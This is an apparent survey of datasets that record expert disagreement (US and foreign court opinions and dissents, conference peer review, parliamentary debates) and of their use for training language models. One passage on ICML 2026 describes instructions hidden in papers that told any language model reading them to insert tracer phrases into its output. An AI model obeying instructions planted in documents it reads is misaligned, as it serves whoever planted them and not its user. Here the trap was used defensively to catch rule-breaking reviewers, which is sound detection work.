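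In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted cases with two opposing answers, so they collected all 489 cases in their source volumes, from December 2005 to June 2025, that have exactly one opinion of the Court and exactly one dissent. Henderson and colleagues say the Court hears arguments in 70 to 80 cases a year, which would be 1,400 to 1,600 over twenty terms, so about a third of argued cases seem to qualify. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the Court has recently heard closer to 60 cases a year. The share with any dissent must be higher still, because Zheng and colleagues left out cases with two or more dissents.

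The researchers then sampled 110 cases for closer study. For each of the 11 justices who had written the most opinions, they chose the five most recent cases in which that justice wrote the opinion of the Court and the five most recent in which that justice wrote the dissent. Two opinions can disagree without answering the same question, so for each sampled case the researchers reviewed the wording of a yes-or-no question until the opinion and the dissent gave opposite answers to it. Three annotators with legal training recorded the answers, and a law professor settled any disagreements. The researchers did not apply this check to the other 379 cases, which might also pass it.

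| Step | Supreme Court cases, December 2005 to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Argued before the Court | Roughly 1,400 to 1,600 |
| One opinion of the Court and one dissent | 489 |
| Sampled by author, with the opposite answers checked by experts | 110 |

*Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017), an analysis of the Court's votes, finds that consensus dominates and that the dissenting groups vary so much that the most common ones don't represent the rest. This variety is an advantage for training, because if the same justices always opposed each other, a model could learn to recognise the camp and ignore the argument.

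The federal appeals courts hear many more cases than the Supreme Court, but their judges agree with each other much more often than the justices do. One reason is that the Supreme Court chooses its cases and often picks questions on which lower courts have disagreed. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) uses 500 appeals decisions in which the panel split two to one. It leaves out cases under 10,000 characters, which tend to involve simple procedural questions, and those over 50,000, which are hard to summarise. It also leaves out lawsuits between citizens of different states, because they apply state law, which varies. At four characters per token, the 500 cases have at most 6.25 million tokens, or about 0.03% of the case law in the Common Pile.

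That sample was deliberately small, and a developer could find many more divided cases. The Common Pile's statistics cover documents and tokens but not dissents, so any estimate has to assume a rate. If 2% of its 6.7 million cases had a dissent, there would be about 135,000 of them, and at 10% there would be 670,000. The lower figure seems more realistic because the collection includes trial courts, where a judge sits alone and nobody can dissent. Even 135,000 disputes argued by experts on both sides would be valuable, but somebody would have to confirm that the two opinions in each case address the same question. Zheng and colleagues needed three annotators and a professor to do this for 110 cases.

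Zheng and colleagues also used their 110 cases to test ten recent models. Given only the facts and the question, the models chose the Court's answer 91% of the time and the dissent's 9%. The majority may usually have the better argument, or the models may remember the outcome. Supreme Court decisions are among the most widely copied legal texts, and all these cases were old enough to have been in the training data. Claude Opus 5 chose the Court's answer 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 91%, but this difference doesn't show which explanation is right, since a stronger model could be better at both remembering and reasoning. A fair test would need cases decided after the models' training ended.

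The researchers then gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, built from that justice's earlier opinions, and asked how the justice would answer. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% for justices who wrote dissents and fell from 91% to 83% for justices who wrote the Court's opinions. The models made some use of the dissenters' profiles, but in most cases they still predicted that the dissenter would agree with the Court. A model trained on opinions and outcomes is likely to favour the winning side in the same way, and pairing each opinion with its dissent is one way to counter this.

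### Oral argument

Oral argument is the only public stage of a case at which the judges speak in real time. They interrupt, pose hypothetical cases and press lawyers on the weakest point of a brief. In a flooding case, a lawyer who prepared to discuss the slope of the land may have to say at once whether the defendants would also be liable for a burst pipe. Supreme Court justices also use questions to make points to each other, so a transcript can give some idea of the discussion that continues in their private conference.

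The lawyers argue for the side that hired them, as debaters do for the side they drew, but lawyers have more reason to concede a point. A concession can narrow the dispute, and refusing to make an obvious one damages their credibility with the court. Concessions can also affect the result, as in a judgment quoted by Xuan and colleagues, where the court dismissed an appeal partly because of a concession by the appellant.

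Supreme Court oral arguments produce little text. If each argument lasts an hour and people speak at 150 words a minute, 75 arguments a year produce about 0.9 million tokens. Pile of Law contains transcripts of these arguments, but its table gives no usable size for them. The table lists about 63,000 documents, which would take nearly 800 years to accumulate at 80 arguments a year, and the word counts are identical to those for Supreme Court filings, probably because somebody copied the wrong row. Recordings from the federal appeals courts could add a lot of text, but developers would first have to transcribe them and identify the speakers.

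A transcript of an oral argument also needs the case's outcome attached. A justice who asks a lawyer hostile questions may oppose the lawyer's argument or may be testing it because she wants to accept it, and only her vote can show which. Supreme Court votes are public and easy to match to the arguments.

### Courts outside the United States

Some courts publish no dissents. In France, judges deliberate in secret by law, and rulings of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, do not disclose how its members voted. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) covers 86,464 of the court's civil rulings from 2016 to 2025. Such rulings cannot supply pairs of opposing opinions, but they do supply a judgment of the lower court's work, since the Court of Cassation either quashes the decision under appeal or rejects the appeal.

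The European Court of Human Rights allows dissents but publishes them only occasionally. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) reports that lone dissents are common and that the dissenter is sometimes the judge from the country whose conduct is at issue. That judge's vote may reflect familiarity with the country, sympathy for its government or a better legal argument, and a label that records only "dissent" does not distinguish between these reasons. The study also found contradictory information about the outcome in about 2% of the training cases, mostly cases the Court had struck off its list.

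Researchers have also labelled the kinds of reasons that courts give. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) compiled 300,511 Czech decisions and had legal experts label the arguments in 272 of them, all from the country's two supreme courts, using eight types. They class four types as formalistic: the wording of a rule, its place in the legal system, earlier cases and scholarly commentary. The other four are legislative history, principles, the purpose of a rule and practical consequences.

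Koref and colleagues illustrate the difference with an appeal that arrives one day after a 15-day limit because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic court dismisses it because the statute has no exception for illness, while a less formalistic court accepts it because the limit was not meant to punish people in that situation. Labels like these could help a developer select opinions that weigh purposes and consequences, since that kind of reasoning is more useful outside law than the wording of a Czech statute.

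| Corpus | Size | What it preserves of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Case law in the Common Pile | 6.7 million cases, 19.4 billion tokens | Dissents where courts published them |
| Opinions in Pile of Law | 4.5 million documents, 10.2 billion words | Dissents where courts published them |
| Filings in Pile of Law | 2 million documents, 7.15 billion words | Both sides' briefs, mixed with other papers |
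| Zheng and colleagues | 489 US cases, 110 annotated | One opinion of the Court and one dissent |
| *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* | 500 US cases | One majority opinion and one dissent |
| *HKJudge* | 4,000 judgments, 6.5 million tokens | Parties' arguments as the court reports them |
| Koref and colleagues | 300,511 Czech decisions, 272 annotated | Types of argument |
| *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* | 86,464 rulings | Whether the court quashed the lower decision |

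### Copyright and the names of the parties

US court opinions are unusually free to use. Federal opinions have no copyright because federal employees write them as part of their job. State opinions are also free to use because the Supreme Court held in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888) that judges cannot own the copyright in what they write for the court. Commercial publishers can still have rights in the summaries they add. The copyright status of briefs is less certain, since private lawyers write most of them and filing a document with a court does not by itself give up the copyright.

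Public-domain texts aren't always available in a usable form. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many public-domain books exist only on paper or in archives that restrict bulk access. Old court reports had the same problem until somebody scanned them. Baack and colleagues also warn that the licence on a collection doesn't change the legal status of the documents in it.

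The terms of use are stricter elsewhere. The Hong Kong government holds the copyright in the judgments that Xuan and colleagues used and makes them available for private and academic use, which may not cover a company training a commercial model. BAILII, the main free archive of British and Irish judgments, forbids users from storing copies. Henderson and colleagues cite this as a reason their English-language collection is mostly American.

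Privacy is harder to resolve, because the people in a case did not choose to contribute to a dataset. The neighbour in the drain case would appear by name in a US opinion, perhaps alongside her income and the state of her marriage. Henderson and colleagues compare how countries handle this. US federal courts normally name the parties but remove dates of birth and account numbers. They protect the identities of minors and generally let people who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym. German courts omit all identifying information from published judgments. In Canada, a court may seal a criminal record after a period of good behaviour.

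Henderson and colleagues suggest treating the US rules as a minimum for training data. That minimum seems too low for people whose records a court later seals, because removing a file from the court's website does not remove it from a model that has memorised it or from any copies of the dataset that survive. Kandpal and colleagues applied a filter for personal information to their case law. Replacing each party's name with a consistent pseudonym would go further and would lose little of the training value, since a model can learn from a legal argument without knowing who the parties were.

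### What a model could learn from courts

The strongest reason to use court records is that they come from experts who must decide and explain their decisions. Judges have to decide the drain case even if both sides have a point, while the panel on *Question Time* can leave it open. A developer could combine the public records of one case: both sides' briefs, the oral argument, the opinion, any dissent, and the later history if another court reviewed it. These would show experts arguing, being questioned and receiving a reasoned answer, with only the judges' conference and drafts missing. A model would probably learn more about deliberation from this combined record than from many times as much text from opinions alone.

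However, the material covers only law, and it is uncertain how far the skill transfers. Henderson and colleagues hypothesize that practice with legal analogies could help a model reason in other areas. Kandpal and colleagues assessed their sources partly by training a small model on each one and testing it on general benchmarks. In the final mixture, they used the case law once but repeated many other sources six times, and they left it out of the higher-quality selection for the end of training. This is weak evidence against using court text, because those benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and common sense, and nobody measured whether the model argued better.

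Courts also hear a skewed sample of disputes. Most people in a dispute never sue, and most who sue settle before a decision. Appeals mainly come from people who can afford them and whose cases are uncertain enough to be worth another attempt. This selection may help teach a model to handle hard questions, but a model that treated these cases as typical would wrongly predict that most disagreements are finely balanced.

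Using authority as a reason is the habit most likely to cause trouble outside law. In the Hong Kong corpus, the labels for a court's reasoning mostly name the authority it relies on, such as a case, a statute or established practice. This is legitimate in law, because similar cases should have similar outcomes and a lower court has to follow a higher one even if it disagrees. But it would be a mistake for Ruth to argue that the keepers should blame standing water again because they blamed it in 2019, since that would give Imran no reason to doubt his photograph. A model trained heavily on opinions might pick up this way of arguing along with the useful habits of distinguishing cases and answering objections.

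Finally, most of this material has no ground truth. DNA tests occasionally show that a convicted person was innocent, but no test can settle a question of legal interpretation, such as whether a statute covers drains. The nearest substitute is reversal by a higher court, which is also a human judgment, but one made by judges who did not take part in the first decision. In France, reversals are common enough to learn from. The Court of Cassation quashed 28,144 of the 86,464 civil decisions in the corpus, or 32.5%, and the rate stayed near a third throughout the decade.

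Labeling each case "reversed" or "upheld" would still mislead a model about many of them. Nearly 60% of the French reversals were partial, leaving some of the lower court's decision in place. The Court also rules on each ground of appeal separately, and in 39% of the reversals it accepted at least one ground and rejected another. If the keepers appealed on two grounds and won on one, the label "reversed" would reward the losing argument as well as the winning one. A model can learn from the outcome which argument succeeded only if each ground has its own label.

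## Peer review of scientific papers

Court records lack the judges' opening views and their changes of mind. Peer review can supply both, because reviewers write an opinion before they see anyone else's and may revise it after the authors reply. Machine-learning conferences publish a large part of this exchange. But the final decisions depend heavily on which reviewers a paper gets, and language models now write a growing share of the reviews.

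### One submission from upload to decision

Suppose a research group submits a paper to a conference that uses OpenReview. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, helps find at least three reviewers, who each first read the paper alone. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form that the NeurIPS conference used in 2021. The form asked reviewers for a summary, an assessment of originality, quality, clarity and significance, the paper's limitations, a rating from 1 to 10, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A rating of 6 meant the paper was marginally above the acceptance threshold, and a 5 meant it was marginally below.

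Suppose the ratings are 7, 5 and 4. The reviewer who gave the 5 objects that every photograph of an infected tree came from the same orchard, so the program may have learned to recognise the orchard. The authors have a week to post a rebuttal. They test the program on photographs from two other orchards and report that it still works. The reviewer raises the rating to 6. The reviewers also discuss the paper with each other and with the area chair, who writes a meta-review explaining the recommendation based on the reviews, rebuttal and discussion. More senior chairs compare recommendations across papers and make the final decisions.

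This covers five of the six parts on the checklist. The first reviews give the opening views, the rebuttal answers them, and the paper and the new test provide the evidence. The changed rating records a change of mind, and the meta-review gives reasons for the resolution. Only ground truth is missing, because nobody independently establishes whether the paper deserved to be accepted.

The changed rating is hard to interpret. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a study of a language-processing conference in which a reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. The reviewer of the fungus paper may have moved from 5 to 6 because of the new photographs or because a colleague had given it a 7. A model can learn which argument persuaded the reviewer only if the reviewer wrote down why the rating changed.

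### What each conference publishes

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, makes its reviews and discussions public, including those of rejected papers. In 2021, NeurIPS kept submissions confidential during review, then released the reviews of accepted papers, and those of rejected papers if their authors chose to. ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, released the reviews of accepted papers in 2026.

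Few authors publish the reviews of a rejected paper. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 16,900 NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2024 with public reviews. Only 666 of these (4%) were rejected, although NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions. Training data drawn from these reviews would therefore contain many objections that authors overcame and few that led to rejection. ICLR's record is much more balanced. Of the 36,113 papers in Huang's data for 2017 to 2025, the conference accepted 11,213 and rejected 17,426, and authors withdrew 7,474.

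Even at ICLR, the public record is missing parts of the exchange. Reviewers and area chairs can usually post comments that only they can read, and these often stay hidden after the decision, like a court's private conference. When a reviewer changes a score, OpenReview also replaces the old one. Anyone who downloads only the current page might see a final score of 6 but not the original 5, and would miss the change unless the reviewer mentioned it in a comment.

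### What the datasets keep

Sun and colleagues count more than 36,000 ICLR threads from 2017 to 2025, and Huang's data for those years contain 134,912 reviews. At about 700 tokens each, the reviews total about 94 million tokens, or half a percent of the size of the case law in the Common Pile. But the collection includes more than 28,000 papers on which several experts gave separate opinions and the conference reached a decision, compared with 489 cases in the set of paired Supreme Court opinions.

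| Dataset | Contents | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead | 14,700 papers, 10,700 reviews | Reviews, scores on separate qualities, decisions | Rebuttals |
| NLPeer | 5,672 papers, 11,515 reviews | Reviews and scores on separate qualities | Rebuttals |
| DISAPERE | 506 reviews, each with its rebuttal | Links between objections and answers | Decisions |
| MOPRD | Papers from the journal PeerJ | Manuscript versions, reviews, rebuttal letters, decisions | Machine-learning conferences |
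| Re² | 19,926 papers, 70,668 reviews | Reviews, rebuttals, score changes, meta-reviews, decisions | Hidden discussion among reviewers |

PeerRead has fewer reviews than papers, so many of its papers have a decision but no reasons for it. A decision alone is enough to train a model to predict acceptance, but not to teach it how to criticise a paper. DISAPERE has only 506 threads, but its annotators marked, sentence by sentence, which objection each part of a rebuttal answers. For teaching a model to judge whether an answer meets an objection, these threads could be more useful than PeerRead's 10,700 reviews, which have no rebuttals.

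*Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete of the five, with data from 24 conferences and 21 workshops. The researchers point out that authors often revise a paper in response to its reviews, and that most earlier datasets may store the revised version. In the example, the stored paper would contain photographs from three orchards and the reviewer would complain that the photographs came from only one. A model trained on this pair would learn to make false objections. For *Re²*, the researchers looked up each conference's deadline and took the last version that authors had uploaded before it. Two older datasets in their comparison contain more reviews, but *Re²* is the largest that guarantees each paper is the original submission.

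They then turned the rebuttals into conversations. OpenReview limits the length of a post, so authors often split one answer over several, and the researchers joined these into a single turn. They removed posts that only reminded a silent reviewer to respond. When authors had answered several reviewers at once, the researchers added the general answer to each conversation as reference material. The resulting dataset covers 53,818 rebuttals and discussions on 14,830 papers. Each conversation is between the author and one reviewer, so the dataset is a poor record of reviewers persuading each other.

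### Journals outside machine learning

Other fields have public reviews too, mostly in journals. *The EMBO Journal*, which covers molecular biology, began publishing its review files in 2009, and *eLife* has published decision letters and authors' responses since it started in 2012. *Nature Communications* publishes the files for papers submitted since November 2022, and *Nature* for those submitted since June 2025. A typical file quotes each comment and puts the authors' answer directly below it, so objections are already matched to replies.

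*The EMBO Journal* and the two *Nature* journals publish review files only for accepted papers, which leaves the same gap as at NeurIPS. Other journals avoid this gap. Since 2023, *eLife* has published every paper it sends out for review, with the reviews, and no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. *F1000Research* publishes articles before review and then adds signed reviews, so an article that fails review stays online with the reasons. *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* posts manuscripts for public discussion before the editor decides whether to accept them.

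Two of the datasets in the table draw on journals. MOPRD uses *PeerJ*, which publishes mainly in biology and medicine and lets authors release the review history. Most of the papers in NLPeer come from *F1000Research*, although Zhang and colleagues list only language-processing conferences as its sources. Peer review outside machine learning therefore has a substantial public record. Using it requires collecting files from many publishers, usually as PDFs, and few of the files describe a rejection.

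### When two committees review the same paper

Two experiments at NeurIPS show that the decision to accept or reject a paper depends substantially on who reviewed it. The decision is therefore an imperfect measure of a paper's quality for developers who want to use these records.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. The committees accepted the same 22 papers, rejected the same 101, and disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

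Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They randomly split each paper's reviewers and area chairs into two committees that reviewed separate copies of the paper, and neither committee knew the other existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees rejected 50.6% of the papers their counterparts accepted and accepted 14.9% of the papers their counterparts rejected.

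The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so two committees that decided at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%. A program that rejected every paper would match a committee's decision 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the second committee did (77.0%). A model can therefore score 77% at predicting decisions without having learned anything about research. The second committee is still far more useful than the program, because about half of the papers it accepts were also accepted by the first, while the program accepts none.

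Some of the disagreement is mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could go either way, and counting those cases as agreement where they plausibly should be lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Area chairs were told on the form that these marks would not be shared with authors, so someone working from public data can't use them to remove the doubtful labels. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved talks or spotlights, the conference's honors for the best papers. One chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

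For 50 papers in the experiment, the authors responded only on the copy with the higher average score, although the organisers had asked them to respond on both. The two committees therefore judged different exchanges, and some of their disagreement may reflect the missing response.

ICLR has never run such an experiment, so Huang estimated the result from its public scores. The method assumes that each score combines the paper's quality with the reviewer's noise, and separates the two using the spread of scores on the same paper. It then simulates two new committees for every paper and counts how often they disagree. The estimated disagreement rate is 20% to 25% each year, with no clear trend. Huang also tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS result, leaving out withdrawn papers. It predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the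 ICLR estimates may be somewhat low. They are also exploratory work by a single author, but they give no reason to think ICLR's labels are much less noisy than those of NeurIPS.

The results are slightly more encouraging for preference pairs, in which a developer pairs an accepted paper with a rejected one and marks the accepted one as better. If a second committee behaved as in 2021 and judged the two papers independently, it would accept only the same paper 42% of the time, only the other paper 8% of the time, and both or neither the remaining half of the time. Few pairs would therefore be clearly in the wrong order, but half would teach the model a distinction that another committee would not have made.

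Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to differences of opinion. They split the variation in scores into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, each reviewer's general harshness, and each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Quality and opinion contributed about equally to the variation that remained after they removed harshness. They also warned against treating agreement as the goal, because two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

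Their closest substitute for ground truth was the number of citations after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Citations measure attention as much as quality, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, review scores seem better suited to filtering out weak papers than to ranking good ones.

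Sun and colleagues respond to the concern that the data is too noisy to use by proposing that models learn why experts disagree instead of predicting a single correct verdict. This makes good use of the reviews, since scores of 7 and 4 with reasons are more informative than the word "reject". But it requires reviewers to have formed their own opinions.

### Pangram's count of AI-written reviews

In November 2025, authors at ICLR 2026 complained that language models had written some of the reviews of their papers. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, downloaded all the conference's reviews and checked them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, which implies a total of about 75,700. More than half of all the reviews showed some sign of AI involvement.

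The company used EditLens, a model that sorts text into five levels from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran it on the reviews of ICLR 2022, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. If it were misclassifying formal academic prose as AI output, it should have made many more errors on those reviews.

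The control does not show how often EditLens mistakes polished human reviews, which are harder to classify, for fully generated text. In 2025, many reviewers wrote their own notes and asked a model to polish the English, which ICLR allowed, but hardly anyone did this in 2021, when the control reviews were written. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors frequently classed polished human reviews as AI-written. The control also doesn't measure how many AI reviews the software missed. Pangram has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, although it published its results for others to inspect.

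Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over the judgment to AI as well as the writing. Another explanation is that reviewers who rely on AI are more lenient to begin with, perhaps because they are less experienced or less interested. Separating these explanations requires an experiment.

### An experiment at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues ran one at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. The conference had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use the models to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

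The researchers randomly selected a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the conservative one. Separately, they randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies and compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome for papers | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
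| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Scores and decisions hardly differed. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, but that difference in quality disappeared between reviewers of the same paper.

The experiment does not show that AI-written reviews give the same scores as human ones, because it assigned reviewers to policies and many broke them. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's software on a sample of reviews. Among the randomised reviewers, it classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of only 13 percentage points. The difference in average scores between the two groups was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only by changing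 how many reviews were AI-written, an AI-written review could be about half a point more generous than a human one, on a six-point scale, and the experiment might not have detected it. So Emi's explanation could still be correct.

An anonymous survey in July 2026, after reviewing had ended, also found many violations. Of the respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. Of the nearly 20,000 people eligible or formerly eligible, 1,486 responded, and the survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught, so the true rates may well be higher.

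The conference had caught them by hiding instructions in each paper under the ban, which told any language model that read the paper to include two phrases, chosen from about 170,000, in its output. The phrases turned up in around 1.5% of the 53,000 reviews concerned, and the organisers rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. This method almost never leads to a false accusation, but it misses anyone who used a model without uploading the file or who deleted the phrases. The three figures for the ban therefore measure different things. The 1.5% covers reviews caught by the hidden phrases, the 22.5% covers confessions, and the figure of roughly half covers text that a detector judged to be written with a model's help.

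### Why newer reviews may add less

ICLR's collection of reviews has grown fastest in the years when reviewers were most likely to use AI. Wu and colleagues list 122,942 reviews of papers with decisions from ICLR 2017 to 2025, and 53% of them come from the last two conferences. Reviewers for ICLR 2023 finished their first reviews just before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, so that is roughly the last year without this problem. Keeping only the reviews through that year leaves about 58,000. Adding ICLR 2026 would more than double that number, but Pangram's results suggest that over half of the new reviews involved AI.

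If a reviewer gives the paper under review to a language model and posts the answer, the several hundred tokens added to the record contain no human opinion. A developer could produce the same text by giving the paper to the model directly. Training on it as though it were expert judgment would teach a new model to imitate an older one, and repeating this over generations of models risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

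Generated reviews also affect more of the data than the reviews themselves. ICLR 2026 had about four reviews per paper, so if the fully generated ones were scattered at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one. A developer who discarded every affected thread would lose most of that year's threads. Two reviewers who consult the same model may also make the same mistake, which looks like independent agreement. Area chairs use language models too. At ICML, 47% of those who answered the survey had used one, and nearly half of those who described how they used it said it helped them combine the reviewers' views. A meta-review that explains a decision may therefore be a model's summary of generated reviews.

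Wu and colleagues found that reviews have also grown longer and more fluent since language models became available. They contain more summary and less discussion of originality and of whether others could repeat the work, which are the questions where an expert is hardest to replace.

But discarding every review with AI involvement would waste a lot of human judgment. In the ICML survey, 74% of the reviewers who used a model said they used it to edit or polish their own writing. A reviewer who notices that all the infected trees came from one orchard, writes this in rough English and has a model tidy the sentence has still contributed the kind of judgment that makes the record useful. Detectors examine the wording, so they can't tell who had the idea. A sensible compromise would be to use the reviews up to ICLR 2023 as a core and add later threads in which the reviewer raised a specific objection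 and the authors answered it with new evidence. The answer provides some evidence of whether the objection was worth making.

### Who should be allowed to use the reviews

Sun and colleagues argue that the research community should protect OpenReview as a shared asset as well as use it. They propose common benchmarks for judging reviews, writing rebuttals and summarising disagreements, and want the resulting tools to help reviewers do better work. They fear that new reviewers will copy bad habits from existing reviews. They illustrate this with a model from population genetics in which each year's reviewers imitate the previous year's reviews, and bad habits take longer to reverse once the field has grown. The simulation uses no measurements of real reviews, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions. The ICML survey is better evidence that reviewers are under strain.

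The paper calls for protecting reviewers' and authors' privacy, but none of the objections it answers concerns consent or licences. Both matter, because people wrote these reviews to help a conference choose papers. An ICLR reviewer knows that strangers will read the review, but that is different from agreeing to let a company train a commercial model on it. At NeurIPS, a rejected paper's authors decide whether to publish its reviews, although the reviewers wrote them. A defender of open use can answer that reviewers accept these rules when they volunteer, and that the public benefits from better scientific tools. That answer is reasonable for research, but weaker for a company that sells the result, especially if the reviewers volunteered before anyone trained language models on such text.

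A reviewer normally owns the copyright in a review unless the conference's terms provide otherwise, and making a review public doesn't by itself give others permission to copy it. As with collections of court documents, a dataset's makers cannot license rights they never had. Developers would therefore have to check the terms for each venue and year. *F1000Research*, however, publishes its signed reviews under a licence that allows reuse with credit.

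Anonymity is the most fragile of the protections. Reviewers can criticise a powerful researcher because the researcher doesn't know who they are. In November 2025, somebody used a flaw in OpenReview to obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large number of ICLR 2026 submissions. According to its timeline, ICLR then found public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. In a later retrospective, ICLR described reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored the reviews to an earlier state and assigned new area chairs. That protected the decisions but probably also erased some honest changes of mind, so the ICLR 2026 record is a poor source for studying them.

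A training corpus could make such exposure worse if it linked all the reviews by one person, since identifying the author of one review would identify the author of the others. But those links help separate harsh reviewers from weak papers. Cortes and Lawrence could do this because they knew which scores came from the same person. Huang did not try to link reviewers across papers, and so had to count harshness as noise. A conference could resolve this conflict between privacy and usefulness by correcting the scores for harshness and releasing only the corrected scores.

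The organisers of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences, asked reviewers and authors to donate their texts for research, and NLPeer includes the donated texts. The donations cover only a few hundred papers, far fewer than anyone can download from ICLR, but the reviewers agreed to the use of their reviews.

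## Parliaments, meetings and online working groups

A conference decides on a paper at least partly because of what its reviewers and authors wrote to each other. In many parliaments, however, speeches barely affect the vote because parties tell their members how to vote before the debate starts. This matters for training because the reasons in a transcript can explain an outcome only if they helped produce it. Recorded speech has more influence in committees and council meetings. When online groups decide in writing, the record contains most of the argument that led to the decision.

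### Parliaments and hearings

In the British House of Commons, party managers called whips tell members how to vote, and most members obey nearly every time. A government with a majority therefore knows the result of a vote in advance, and members can vote without having heard the debate. A member who speaks against a government bill is mainly addressing voters, journalists and their own party. The speech gives real reasons, but they serve more to justify the member's position than to persuade the people in the room.

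Debates matter more on free votes, when party whips let members decide for themselves, usually on a question of conscience. The Commons held free votes on a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, and passed it by 330 to 275 in November 2024 and by 314 to 291 in June 2025. Some members changed sides between the two votes and explained why in public. The official record lists every vote by name, so a developer could match a member's speeches to a change of position. But committee work, letters from constituents or private conversations in the seven months between the votes may have changed the member's mind.

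House of Lords debates may also be useful training data despite their small audience, because many members belong to no party and governments regularly lose votes there.

The official record of these debates is called Hansard, and Kandpal and colleagues included it in the Common Pile. Their copy covers Commons debates from 1918 onward, Lords debates from 1999 onward, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and questions to the Mayor of London. After filtering, it contains 47,909 documents and about 2.4 billion tokens. (The paper's figure of 14.4 billion counts the text six times because the training mixture repeated it.) Some of the text is ministers' written answers to questions, with no further exchange. Each document contains a complete session, about 50,000 tokens on average, so a reply stays in the same document as the speech it answers even if they are hours apart.

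ParlaMint, a European research project, has put the debates of more than two dozen national and regional parliaments into a common format, with over a billion words in total. It labels each speaker's party and whether that party was in government or opposition. Developers can use these labels to test a model that predicts votes. If the model does no better than a program given only the speaker's party, it has probably learned nothing from the arguments.

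US congressional hearings have more direct questioning. Committee members question witnesses, who have to answer at once and in front of people who know the subject. However, the committee chooses the witnesses, members of the House usually get five minutes each, and many use the time to make a speech. The committee votes on a bill at a separate meeting, so the transcript of a hearing rarely includes a decision. The Common Pile contains hearings among 2.7 million documents from the US Government Publishing Office. They are mixed with budget reports and issues of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, so a developer who wanted the hearings would have to separate them. Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of that source in training.

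### What transcription removes

Hansard's reporters leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, but they keep anything that adds to the argument. The *Congressional Record*, which covers debates on the floor of the US Congress, allows more changes, and members can revise their remarks and insert speeches they never gave. The printed edition marks inserted speeches with a different typeface or a bullet, but the typeface is lost in plain text. A model could then learn from what looks like an exchange even though one side never heard the other.

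Even honest editing removes a lot of what happens in a conversation. For *TEIDAN*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of three people talking in Japanese and English and transcribed almost every sound. They split the speech at pauses of at least a fifth of a second, and tagged fillers, broken-off words, laughter and "backchannels", short signals such as "mm-hm". The English recordings have 17,370 stretches of speech, and 10,097 remained after the researchers excluded backchannels, laughter and coughs. The excluded 42% would make up a much smaller share of the words, because most of these stretches are very short, but they show whether listeners were following, agreeing or losing patience.

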